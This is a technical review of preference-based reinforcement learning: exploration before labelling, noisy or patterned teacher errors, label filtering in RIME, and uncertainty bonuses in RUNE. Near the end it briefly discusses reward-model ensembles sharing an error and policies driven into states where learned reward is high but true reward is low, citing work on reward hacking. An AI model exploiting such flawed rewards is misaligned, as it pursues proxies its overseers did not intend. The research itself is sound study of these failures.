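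Variety alone also doesn't make a good question once the reward model has learned something. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that on Quadruped, choosing queries that were as different from one another as possible did no better than choosing at random, and worse than choosing pairs the reward model was unsure about. The exploration reward is therefore best suited to the short period before a reward model can help choose queries.

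*SENIOR* (2025) changes the exploration reward so that the agent seeks states that are both unfamiliar and similar to those people have preferred. This answers the objection more directly, but only after people have given the first labels, because until then the agent has only novelty to guide it.

Another problem arises when exploration ends. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RIME* that performance drops sharply at the switch from exploring to learning from labels. They attributed the drop to PEBBLE keeping the policy but restarting the Q-function from scratch. The new Q-function learns from a reward model that has seen only a few labels, some of them wrong, and its poor estimates then cause the policy to lose what it learned while exploring. When this happens, the exploration phase still provides the first clips but gives the policy much less of a head start.

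Their remedy is to also train the reward model during exploration to predict the novelty reward, which they first rescale to lie between −1 and 1, the range of the reward model's output. When the labels arrive, the policy, the Q-function and the reward model are consistent, and the agent can keep all three. On Walker and Quadruped, this made the drop smaller and the recovery faster. The test used a teacher that gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, which makes the drop easy to see, so it may overstate the problem for a careful labeller. The remedy also has a drawback in principle, because the first labels must now correct a model that has learned to score novelty highly.

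### Harm before the first label

An agent that explores without feedback hasn't been told what to avoid. A fall in simulation does no damage, but on a real robot the exploration reward encourages unusual postures, speeds and contacts, some of which will break the robot or hurt someone nearby. Preference learning is supposed to teach the agent to avoid such harm, but in PEBBLE it begins only after the exploration phase ends.

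Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, acknowledge this conflict in their own method. They train a simulated robot arm on rankings from a vision-language model (an AI system that processes images and text) instead of a human labeller. Because they eventually want the method to work on physical robots, the arm makes only one new attempt at the task between rounds of questions. But each 100,000-step run begins with 9,000 steps of PEBBLE-style exploration, during which the arm may behave undesirably because it has not yet received any feedback.

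They kept the exploration phase because their experiments took place in simulation and because, without it, the first query would have had to draw all its images from roughly one attempt. They suggest that a shorter phase might be safer for real robots. They argue that a large stock of experience matters mainly to methods that search it for informative questions, whereas theirs picks images at random. As evidence, they cite a test on the drawer-opening task in which the vision-language model ranked one set of three images per round instead of four sets. The average success rate fell from 74% to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. But this test changed the number of questions and left the exploration phase as it was, so how short the phase could be is still unknown.

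The other way to avoid the problem is to explore only in simulation and move the finished policy to the real machine. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) did this with a 220-gram drone in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. They used PEBBLE's exploration phase with PPO in a flight simulator, trained the policy on preferences, and then flew the real drone through loops and a vertical figure of eight without further training. This removes the danger for machines that a simulator can model accurately, but it helps less with robots that handle food or work around people, because much of what could go wrong there is hard to simulate.

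### The recipe in later work

Researchers now use PEBBLE's recipe as a starting point and seldom question it. *PRIMT* (2025), which replaces human labels with feedback from large pre-trained models, builds every method it compares on PEBBLE. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) also gives every method the exploration phase, to keep the comparison fair. This is reasonable when researchers want to test something else, but it means that most new results provide no evidence about exploration itself. Label budgets have fallen since PEBBLE, whose smallest were 2,500 labels for pressing a button and 25,000 for sweeping the puck, to 100 and 4,000 in the 2024 experiments. Exploration can't explain this drop because PEBBLE also used it.

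*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) applied the recipe to a harder setting and tested its parts again. LEMUR learns from several teachers who want different things. In one task, one teacher wants a simulated cheetah to run fast and the other wants it to save energy. Each teacher gets a separate reward model. The system trains six policies, each with its own weighting of the teachers' scores, and each teacher can pick the policy that suits them best.

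The first stage is PEBBLE's exploration phase, with the same nearest-neighbour reward but five to ten times as many steps (50,000 to 100,000). Relabelling works as before, except that each stored step has one score per teacher. All six policies share one replay buffer.

Adikari and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on the cheetah task. Removing the shared buffer hurt performance the most, and removing relabelling caused a modest drop. Without exploration, the agent learned faster at first but ended with lower returns. This result supports both sides of the argument about novelty, because the exploration phase delays progress on the task but the broader experience leads to a better final policy. As with PEBBLE, the test covers a single task and doesn't show how many labels the phase saves.

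LEMUR also helps to interpret PEBBLE's original comparison with Preference PPO. When Adikari and colleagues replaced SAC with PPO, learning became far slower, even for an agent trained on the true rewards. That agent needs no labels, so the slowdown comes from PPO needing more steps in the environment, not from how the method uses labels. Some of PEBBLE's lead over Preference PPO may also have come from better sample efficiency, which improves performance for the same number of labels when steps are limited.

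LEMUR relies much more than PEBBLE does on exploration for the clips it shows teachers. PEBBLE's later questions can include clips of the improving agent, whereas LEMUR uses clips from the exploration phase throughout training, so its teachers never judge what the trained policies do. The reward models therefore have to extrapolate from exploratory movement to skilled movement. The Pong agent of Christiano and colleagues went wrong in this situation.

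This worked well on the cheetah task. Over whole runs, the learned rewards scored 0.90 for agreement with the true rewards, where the maximum is 1. On a drawer-closing task they scored only 0.35, though this was still better than the two rival methods tested. Exploration may produce fewer useful clips of a hand closing a drawer than of a cheetah moving its legs, but Adikari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

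They did test the method with human answers, again acting as the teachers themselves. Two teachers each answered 200 queries about the cheetah in under half an hour. The agent trained only on the first teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, while the one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR learned from both sets in a single run, and one of its policies balanced the two styles.

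## 2021–2026: Proofs and tests of exploring first

The tests of PEBBLE and LEMUR did not show whether exploring first generally reduces the number of labels an agent needs. Theorists have studied this question through proofs about simplified agents. Other researchers have tested PEBBLE's method with teachers who make mistakes, and some have questioned whether varied clips are the right ones to ask teachers about.

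### A proof that separates labels from steps

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an algorithm called REGIME that does all its exploring before anyone gives a label. They assume that every state and action has $d$ known features, such as a robot's speed or the height of its torso, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. People compare whole episodes, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The algorithm has five steps:

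1. Explore without labels until a learned model of the environment can predict where any policy would lead.
2. Use this model to find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. Repeat until there are $N$ pairs of policies.
3. Run each pair once in the real environment, which gives $N$ pairs of episodes.
4. Ask people which episode in each pair is better.
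5. Fit the weights to the answers, and choose the policy that scores best under them.

Step 2 measures the difference between two policies as

$$\lVert x\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x},\qquad x=\hat\phi(\pi^0)-\hat\phi(\pi^1)$$

where $\hat\phi(\pi)$ holds the features that policy $\pi$ should produce on average, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records what earlier pairs have covered. After each choice, the algorithm adds $xx^\top$ to $\Sigma$. Suppose $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix, one pair of policies differs by 3 in speed, and another differs by 2 in height. The speed pair scores 3 and the height pair scores 2, so REGIME picks the speed pair. This raises the speed entry of $\Sigma$ from 1 to 10. The same pair would now score only $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95, so the height pair comes next.

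PEBBLE rewards the agent for reaching any unfamiliar state, whereas in REGIME a movement counts as exploration only if it changes a feature that the reward might depend on. REGIME's proof therefore supports exploring first, but not the exploration reward that most of the experiments use.

To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total reward with high probability, REGIME needs at most roughly

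$$N_{\text{labels}}\sim\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_{\text{episode pairs}}\sim\frac{|S|^2|A|\,d+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Both expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode. The size of the environment affects only the number of episodes, because learning how the environment works takes no human answers. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) asks for a label in every round, so its bound on labels is as large as its bound on episodes. Exploring first removes the term $|S|^2|A|d$ from the label count and saves no steps in the environment.

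$\kappa$ reflects how little information a choice provides when one episode is far better than the other. People will nearly always pick the better one whether the gap in total reward is 8 or 9, so their choices are little help in estimating the gap. For the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa=2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest total reward an episode can earn. The table gives the bounds for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, taking $\varepsilon=1$ and ignoring anything the expressions omit.

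| Features | Largest total reward | Labels if asking every round | Labels if exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 403,000 | 2,600 |
| 400 | 1 | 20.1 million | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 5 | 2.66 million | 2.26 million |

With ten features and small rewards, exploring first cuts the bound by a factor of about 156. If every combination of state and action needs its own weight, the factor falls to about five. If rewards are large, the saving is only 15%, because $\kappa$ dominates both counts. The reduction is thus largest when the environment is complicated but what people want from it is simple.

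The figures are useful only for comparison, because the full bound also grows with the fifth power of the episode length, a factor of $10^{15}$ for 1,000-step episodes. Both columns are upper limits, so a smaller figure for REGIME doesn't prove that the other algorithm needs more labels.

Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem with $\kappa$ by having people compare two actions in the same state instead of two episodes. The bound then depends on how much reward a single bad action can lose, which is often far less than the total reward of an episode. But the labeller has to judge each action by what would happen if the agent acted optimally afterwards, which is hard to see from a clip.

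The proof leaves out much of what makes preference learning hard in practice. Neural networks aren't given a short list of the features that matter, and people's mistakes don't follow a formula. Step 2 is also a serious obstacle, because it searches all pairs of policies for the largest difference. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out that this search is computationally intractable even in environments with few states.

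### Exploring with random rewards

Two later algorithms avoid this search by adding random noise to the reward the agent has learned so far, with the most noise where the labels provide the least information. The agent then tries to maximise this slightly altered reward, which leads it to behaviour it would otherwise have missed.

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) lets the agent explore and ask for preferences throughout training. In each round, the agent runs its newest policy and the previous round's policy. It then draws pairs of plausible reward functions and measures how much their estimates of the reward difference between the two episodes vary. It asks a person to compare the episodes only if the average variation within pairs exceeds a threshold.

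They bound the number of labels and the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses during training by not yet behaving optimally. Over $T$ rounds, and ignoring everything except $T$, the bounds are

$$\text{regret}\sim T^{\,1-\beta},\qquad \text{labels}\sim T^{\,2\beta},\qquad 0\le\beta\le\tfrac12$$

where a lower threshold for asking corresponds to a higher $\beta$. With 10,000 rounds and $\beta=1/4$, the regret is about 1,000 and the agent asks about 100 questions. Reducing the regret to about 100 means asking in all 10,000 rounds. An earlier lower bound by other researchers shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off as $T$ grows, though the dependence on the number of features may be far from the best possible.

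Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train a policy on each randomly drawn reward. One version of their method adds random noise to the current reward estimate and keeps regret low. Another trains on the noise alone, which gives up a lot of reward during training but yields a good final policy after about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The noise in this second version depends on which episodes the agent has chosen for comparison but not on their labels, so in principle people could provide all the labels at the end, as in REGIME.

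| | REGIME | Wu and Sun | Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (pure noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent explores | Before any label | Throughout | Throughout, without using the answers |
| What the proof limits | Shortfall of the final policy | Reward lost during training | Shortfall of the final policy |
| Labels | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $T^{2\beta}$ | $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Practical to compute | No | Yes, if rewards and transitions are linear in known features | Yes, given a reliable reinforcement learning algorithm |

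The two bounds on the final policy differ by a factor of $\kappa/d$, apart from small differences in how the papers define $\kappa$. With ten features, REGIME's bound is about half the other when the largest total reward is 1, and about 15 times as large when it is 5. Neither algorithm is always better, and neither proof shows that exploring before the first label is better than exploring between labels.

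Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also tested a version that collects a batch of episode pairs and asks only about the most informative ones, which people can label in parallel. The test used scripted preferences and a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, one of the easiest tasks in robotics. This version did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward and needed far fewer labels than the versions that asked about every pair. All the versions explored with random rewards, so the saving came from choosing which pairs to ask about.

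### Teachers who make mistakes

These proofs allow for noisy answers, but only noise of a known form. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a teacher errs in other ways. Their scripted teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the score of each clip of $H$ steps is

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r$ is the hidden true reward. With infinite $\beta$ and $\gamma=1$, the teacher is perfect. They changed one setting at a time to produce teachers who err:

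- **Noisy:** $\beta=1$, so the teacher sometimes picks the worse clip, most often when the two are close.
- **Mistaken:** the teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- **Short-sighted:** $\gamma=0.9$, so later steps count for more. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

For the teachers that skip queries or call ties, the threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, in a clip of the same length, so it rises as the agent improves. If an agent earns 400 points in 1,000 steps, it averages 20 per 50-step clip. One teacher then skips a query when both clips earn less than 2 points, and the other calls a tie when their totals differ by less than 2 points.

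Wrong answers from teachers did far more harm than ties or skipped queries. PEBBLE and Preference PPO both had an exploration phase, but they often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. On Quadruped, the hardest locomotion task, ties and skipped queries worked better than perfect answers to every query.

Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with most of these teachers, and with one that gave the wrong answer 30% of the time. The last column of the table shows results for their own method, RIME, with the 30%-error teacher. The Walker and Quadruped scores are returns, and the others are success rates in per cent.

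| Task | Perfect | Tying | Skipping | Short-sighted | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 431 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 125 | 301 |
| Button press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 22.0 | 80.0 |
| Hammer | 37.5 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 48.4 | 8.6 | 58.5 |

The differences between the first four teachers are mostly no larger than the variation between runs, which is especially large on Quadruped and Hammer. Wrong answers did much clearer damage. With the 30% teacher, PEBBLE lost half its score on Walker and about four-fifths on Quadruped and the button task, even though that teacher answered two to four times as many queries as the others.

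In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also tested how valuable the early clips are by doubling or halving the size of the first round while keeping the total number of labels fixed. Performance should have improved with a larger first round if exploratory clips were unusually informative, or with a smaller one if they were a waste. Neither change made much difference in most environments.

### Filtering out wrong labels

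The remedy in RIME relies on the reward model to spot wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction is more likely to be a mistake. If the model gave the teacher's answer a probability of $P$, the filter computes $-\ln P$ and compares it with a threshold,

$$\tau=-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta_t s$$

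where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of $-\ln P$ across the labels, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, because the filter should be more tolerant while the model is still poor and the agent keeps reaching new states.

Suppose $\rho=0.2$ and $s=0.5$. Early in training the threshold is 3.21, so the filter ignores any answer whose probability under the model is below 4%. Later the threshold falls to 2.21, and the filter ignores answers below 11%. If the probability is below 0.1%, RIME instead reverses the label and trains on it.

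A filter like this can reinforce its own errors, since a bad reward model will make it reject correct labels. RIME pre-trains the reward model on the novelty reward, which gives the filter a better start than random scores would, but at first the filter may reject correct labels that favour calm, familiar movements.

Cheng and colleagues tested the parts separately. The table shows average scores over five runs.

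| Version | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button press, 10% wrong | Button press, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1 | 22.0 |
| Pre-trained reward model only | 821 | 483 | 92.7 | 25.8 |
| Filtering and reversing only | 688 | 457 | 97.2 | 64.7 |
| All of RIME | 909 | 741 | 99.9 | 80.0 |

On Walker, with 500 or 1,000 labels, the filter helped little without the pre-trained reward model, but on the button task, with 10,000 or 20,000 labels, the filter alone produced most of the improvement. What the agent keeps from exploration therefore seems to matter more when labels are scarce, although the gain from pre-training alone is small compared with the variation between runs.

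RIME still needs more labels when the teacher makes more errors. On Walker, it scored 909 with 500 labels and a 10% error rate, but 741 with 1,000 labels and a 30% error rate. Methods that try to get more out of each label can also be more sensitive to errors. Three such methods (SURF, RUNE and MRN) had lower scores than plain PEBBLE on all six tasks, averaged over five error rates.

Cheng and colleagues had five students with no background in robotics teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, telling them only the goal. With 100 of their labels, RIME learned to do consecutive flips and clearly beat PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, though some of these disagreements may have reflected different ideas of a good backflip rather than mistakes.

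### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Apart from the students, RIME's tests mostly used errors that were equally likely on every query. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that human errors depend on the clips and are more likely when two clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. They simulated several such error patterns at rates from 10% to 40% and trained RIME on the resulting labels.

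One pattern placed the errors on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. On Cheetah with 30% errors, RIME scored 182 with this pattern and 473 with evenly spread errors. With 40% errors, the scores were 2 and 309. This is probably because the filter looks for labels that contradict a confident prediction. If the model puts 55% on one clip and the teacher wrongly picks the other, the loss is only $-\ln 0.45 \approx 0.8$, and the label passes as normal. This is a problem for preference learning in general, because many methods choose to ask about uncertain pairs.

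Other patterns of error did less harm than evenly spread errors. On Walker with 40% errors, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on pairs of clips that were numerically close, and 120 when they were evenly spread. Two similar clips usually deserve similar rewards, so ranking them in the wrong order distorts the learned rewards only slightly.

Li and colleagues found the same effect when a vision-language model did the labelling. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest of three models had an error rate of 45.8%, close to guessing, but the agent learned to balance the pole reasonably well. When the errors were random but equally frequent, the agent failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, even the largest model had an error rate of 29.6%, and no agent learned the task.

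They also report that methods with no filter often did better than RIME. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If RIME and the three methods it was compared with were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so the result is bad for RIME on Cheetah and slightly favourable on Walker and Quadruped.

None of these simulated patterns comes from measurements of human labellers. But if people make mistakes mostly when two clips are similar, varied exploration should reduce their mistakes by giving them pairs they can tell apart.

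### Varied clips and relevant clips

The strongest objection to asking people about varied experience is that a label can improve the reward model in a region the agent no longer visits, which doesn't help the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why elaborate ways of choosing queries often do barely better than random choice.

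They demonstrated the problem with an agent that has to reach a goal in a 10-by-10 square as quickly as possible. They trained it with PEBBLE and recorded where the current policy went and which clips the teacher saw. Most of the clips came from places the current policy rarely visited, whether PEBBLE picked queries at random or by disagreement within the ensemble. The agent learned considerably faster when the teacher saw only recent clips.

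Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, draws all its queries from roughly the last ten episodes. It also takes half of each training batch from those episodes, so that the agent practises most where the reward model is most accurate, and it cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. With the same number of labels from a perfect scripted teacher, QPA clearly beat PEBBLE on six locomotion tasks. Hu and colleagues found that the choice of queries worked well only with the change in training data, so it accounts for only part of the improvement.

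A more direct test of variety changed only the source of the queries. When QPA drew 20% or 50% of them from the agent's whole history instead of from recent episodes, performance on the locomotion tasks fell. Old clips might have included good behaviour that the agent had since abandoned, but random sampling would have selected those clips only by chance.

This seems to conflict with REGIME, in which every label goes to a clip collected before the agent has any information about the task. The two cases differ partly in how much the reward model has to learn. If the reward depends on ten known features, labels on any behaviour help to estimate the same ten weights, which apply to all behaviour. But what a neural network learns from clips of crawling may not carry over to running, so with only a few hundred labels, it makes sense to use them on what the agent is doing now.

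The argument applies less to PEBBLE's exploration phase than to LEMUR, which uses exploratory clips in its questions throughout training. In PEBBLE's first round of questions, the exploring policy is the current policy, so its clips are both varied and recent. They become a poor choice only later, after the policy has changed. Hu and colleagues built QPA on PEBBLE and describe their changes as compatible with unsupervised pre-training.

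One drawback of recent clips is that they become more alike as the policy settles down. Wu and Sun compare the newest policy with an older one partly to avoid this. QPA's tests use a perfect teacher, so they don't include the mistakes a person might make when comparing two almost identical strides. Asking only about recent behaviour also can't help an agent that has settled into a mediocre habit, because the teacher can choose only between versions of that habit until the agent tries something else.

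## 2022–2026: Rewarding the agent for reaching states its reward model is unsure about

PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before labelling begins, so it cannot prompt an agent that later settles into mediocre behaviour to try something else. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus that continues during labelling. Their method, RUNE, rewards the agent for reaching states on which the copies of its reward model disagree. Christiano and colleagues had used the same disagreement to choose questions about clips the agent had already produced, whereas RUNE uses it to get the agent to produce new clips worth asking about.

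### The mean plus a little disagreement

RUNE keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase, its relabelling and its ensemble of three reward models, and changes only the reward that trains the policy:

$$r_t=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the three models' scores and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks with every policy update, so the agent eventually pursues only the learned reward. Liang and colleagues tried decay rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve the weight about every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 updates respectively.

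Suppose the three models score one action 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first action has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0, while the second has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.245. If the deviation is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 and added to the mean, the second action gets a reward of 0.52, which is higher than the first action's 0.5. With RUNE's starting weight of 0.05, the second action gets only 0.41, and with the same deviation it would need a mean of at least 0.488 to get the higher reward.

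The bonus is small. The models' scores lie between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three scores can't exceed 0.94, and the bonus can't exceed 0.047 per step. RUNE's bonus therefore mostly affects the choice between actions that the reward model already scores about equally.

The bonus also adds little computation, because PEBBLE already trains the ensemble. After each round of questions, RUNE recomputes both the bonus and the reward for every stored step.

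### Undecided states and new states

The idea of rewarding an agent for disagreement between models comes from Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta's *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019). They trained five models to predict the next state and rewarded the agent where the predictions varied most. An older kind of curiosity reward used a single model's prediction error. That reward fails when the environment is random. If a coin lands on 0 or 1, the best single prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so an agent rewarded for errors can keep watching the coin indefinitely. Five models that have seen enough tosses all predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero.

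Disagreement about the reward falls only when labels resolve it, unlike disagreement about the next state, which falls as the agent gains experience. When a robot arm is learning to open a drawer, for example, a novelty bonus rewards it for waving its hand in a new position. RUNE gives almost no bonus for this if all three reward models have learned from the labels that waving is worthless. But if the arm has gripped the handle hundreds of times and the teacher has never compared pulling with pushing, the models' predictions for pulling may still differ. RUNE then keeps rewarding pulling long after it has stopped being new.

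Early in training, many states earn both the novelty bonus and the uncertainty bonus. Networks that start from different random weights tend to disagree about inputs unlike their training data, so when there are few labels, the reward model is unsure about many new states.

### What five runs can show

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on manipulation tasks from Meta-World with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final success rate, in per cent, over five runs. The method without RUNE is PEBBLE, except on Button Press, where it is Preference PPO.

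| Task | Labels | Without RUNE | With RUNE | Half the labels, without | Half the labels, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 | 94 ± 8 | 99 ± 2 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 8 | 90 ± 14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66 ± 42 | 80 ± 40 | 64 ± 45 | 80 ± 40 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 90 ± 20 | 100 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 |
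| Window Close | 1,000 | 94 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 | 86 ± 28 | 99 ± 2 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 46 ± 20 | 64 ± 18 | 35 ± 31 | 51 ± 27 |

On all seven tasks, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as the plain method with all of them. But the plain method also lost little when its labels were halved. It lost nothing on Sweep Into and two points on Door Unlock. Most of the label budgets were large enough that the table is little help in estimating how many labels RUNE saves.

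Five runs are also too few to support any single comparison. Four perfect runs and one complete failure produce a result of 80 ± 40, so the 20-point gap on Sweep Into is due to one failed run. If the two methods were equally reliable and one of their ten runs failed, it would be a run of the plain method half the time. None of the 14 differences is as large as twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance.

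The full table is better evidence, since RUNE was ahead in 12 comparisons and tied at 100% in the other two. But Liang and colleagues reported RUNE's results at the best decay rate they tried, and the plain method had no such setting to adjust. If they picked the best of three rates for each comparison, RUNE would win about three-quarters of the time even if its bonus were useless. It would then win 12 independent comparisons in a row about 3% of the time, but comparisons at two budgets on the same task are not fully independent. RUNE probably helps under these conditions, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

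The comparison with other bonuses is fairer, because Liang and colleagues chose every method's decay rate from the same options. They gave PEBBLE either a state-entropy bonus throughout training, a bonus for disagreement about the next state, or a bonus for errors in predicting it. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE was faster still on every task they compared. The test fixed the number of labels and measured environment steps, so it shows that RUNE is more sample-efficient, but not whether the other bonuses would save as many labels.

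On the door-opening task, RUNE also learned a reward closer to the true one than PEBBLE did, by a measure that ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. This supports the claim that better exploration leads to more informative labels. But the test used states from a robot moving at random, so it doesn't show how accurate the reward was for the skilled movements that matter at the end of training.

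### RUNE in other people's experiments

*SENIOR* includes an independent test of RUNE on six Meta-World tasks, using 1,000 labels on Door Open and Door Unlock and 250 on the other four. It adds RUNE to PEBBLE and to MRN, a method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting Q-function predicts the labels. The table gives average success rates in per cent over five runs.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE | MRN | MRN with RUNE |
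|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 82 | 54 | 60 | 76 |
| Window Close | 60 | 80 | 66 | 80 |
| Handle Press | 42 | 58 | 62 | 76 |
| Window Open | 20 | 60 | 44 | 78 |
| Door Open | 60 | 60 | 38 | 42 |
| Door Unlock | 52 | 48 | 52 | 66 |
| Average | 53 | 60 | 54 | 70 |

The results with MRN are the best independent support for RUNE, because adding RUNE to MRN improved scores on all six tasks. Adding it to PEBBLE improved scores on three, and almost all of the increase in the average came from Window Open. Here too, a single failed run out of five can change a task's score by up to 20 points.

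On Door Lock, where RUNE did worst, a map of the states the robot visited showed no clear concentration around the lock. *SENIOR* attributes this to RUNE seeking uncertain states whether or not they matter to the task. With *SENIOR*'s preference-guided bonus, the robot was concentrating on the lock within 200,000 steps. PEBBLE averaged 86% with that bonus and a new way of choosing questions.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) compared RUNE with PEBBLE on two simple navigation tasks, using only 4 to 20 labels. RUNE scored lower in six of the eight comparisons, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. After four labels, disagreement between RUNE's three reward models is an unreliable measure of uncertainty.

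Wrong labels are another problem. RUNE did worse than plain PEBBLE in the RIME experiments, perhaps because the copies of the reward model fit a wrong label in different ways. The bonus would then lead the agent to the states the teacher judged wrongly.

### When the copies agree and are wrong

RUNE depends on disagreement among three copies of its reward model to show where the model might be mistaken. But the copies have the same design, learn from the same labels, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. Pathak and colleagues also gave each of their models a different random sample of the data to keep them diverse.

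*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), an analysis of panels of judges that score answers, separates two kinds of error. In the notation used here, the score from model $j$ is

$$\hat r_j=r+c+u_j$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $c$ is an error that all the models share, and $u_j$ is an error particular to model $j$. The standard deviation compares each score with the average, so $c$ cancels out. Suppose the true reward is 0.2 and the models give 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. They are wrong by about 0.5, but their standard deviation is 0.008, and RUNE's bonus is at most 0.0004. No calculation on the scores alone can reveal a shared error of this kind unless one makes further assumptions. It takes outside evidence, such as a new label.

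All three models can easily learn the same error. For example, if every clip the teacher preferred happens to show a robot with its arm raised, they can all learn to reward the raised arm. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such mistakes in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features that accompany good behaviour, noisy labels and missing information about the state all made the mistakes worse. Training on the mistaken reward then led the policy into unfamiliar states where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

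If the models all overrate a behaviour, the agent will seek it out, and the teacher may see a clip of it and correct the mistake. Choosing questions by disagreement makes that correction less likely, because the models' scores for that clip are similar. If the models all underrate a behaviour, neither the average score nor the bonus rewards the agent for trying it, so the teacher may never see it.

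Driss and colleagues tested how much the copies of the reward model differ by training three agents, each on its own copy. If the copies had captured different possible preferences of the teacher, the agents should have behaved differently. In a navigation task, however, the learned rewards looked nearly the same and the agents' paths largely overlapped. On simulated walking tasks, the three agents together did about as well as QPA, which trains one agent on one estimate of the reward. Liang and colleagues found that RUNE worked equally well with three, five or seven copies, which is also consistent with the copies being similar, although three good copies may have been enough.

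PB² addresses this by having one of its three agents follow only the learned reward and giving the other two a bonus for visiting states that set them apart, as long as they still do nearly as well as the first. With 20 labels in a maze, PB² scored 146, compared with 90 for RUNE and 98 for PEBBLE, but with eight labels it scored lowest of all the methods.

Disagreement carries some information about error. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained one language model to write an answer and another to write an alternative that would make an ensemble of preference models disagree about which was better. They checked the pairs against a synthetic source of correct preferences. Training raised the share of pairs on which the ensemble's members disagreed strongly and their average favoured the wrong answer, so seeking disagreement can uncover real mistakes.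 But the researchers call the link only heuristic, because the ensemble's members may agree on a wrong preference, or disagree while their average is right.

### Keeping the copies apart on an acrobatic drone

In their drone experiments, Merk and colleagues used REC ("Reward Ensemble under Confidence"), a method meant to stop the reward model copies from converging. REC makes three changes to Preference PPO.

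The first is to the way the ensemble predicts a choice. REC treats the reward at each step as a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, and adds these up over the clip:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right)$$

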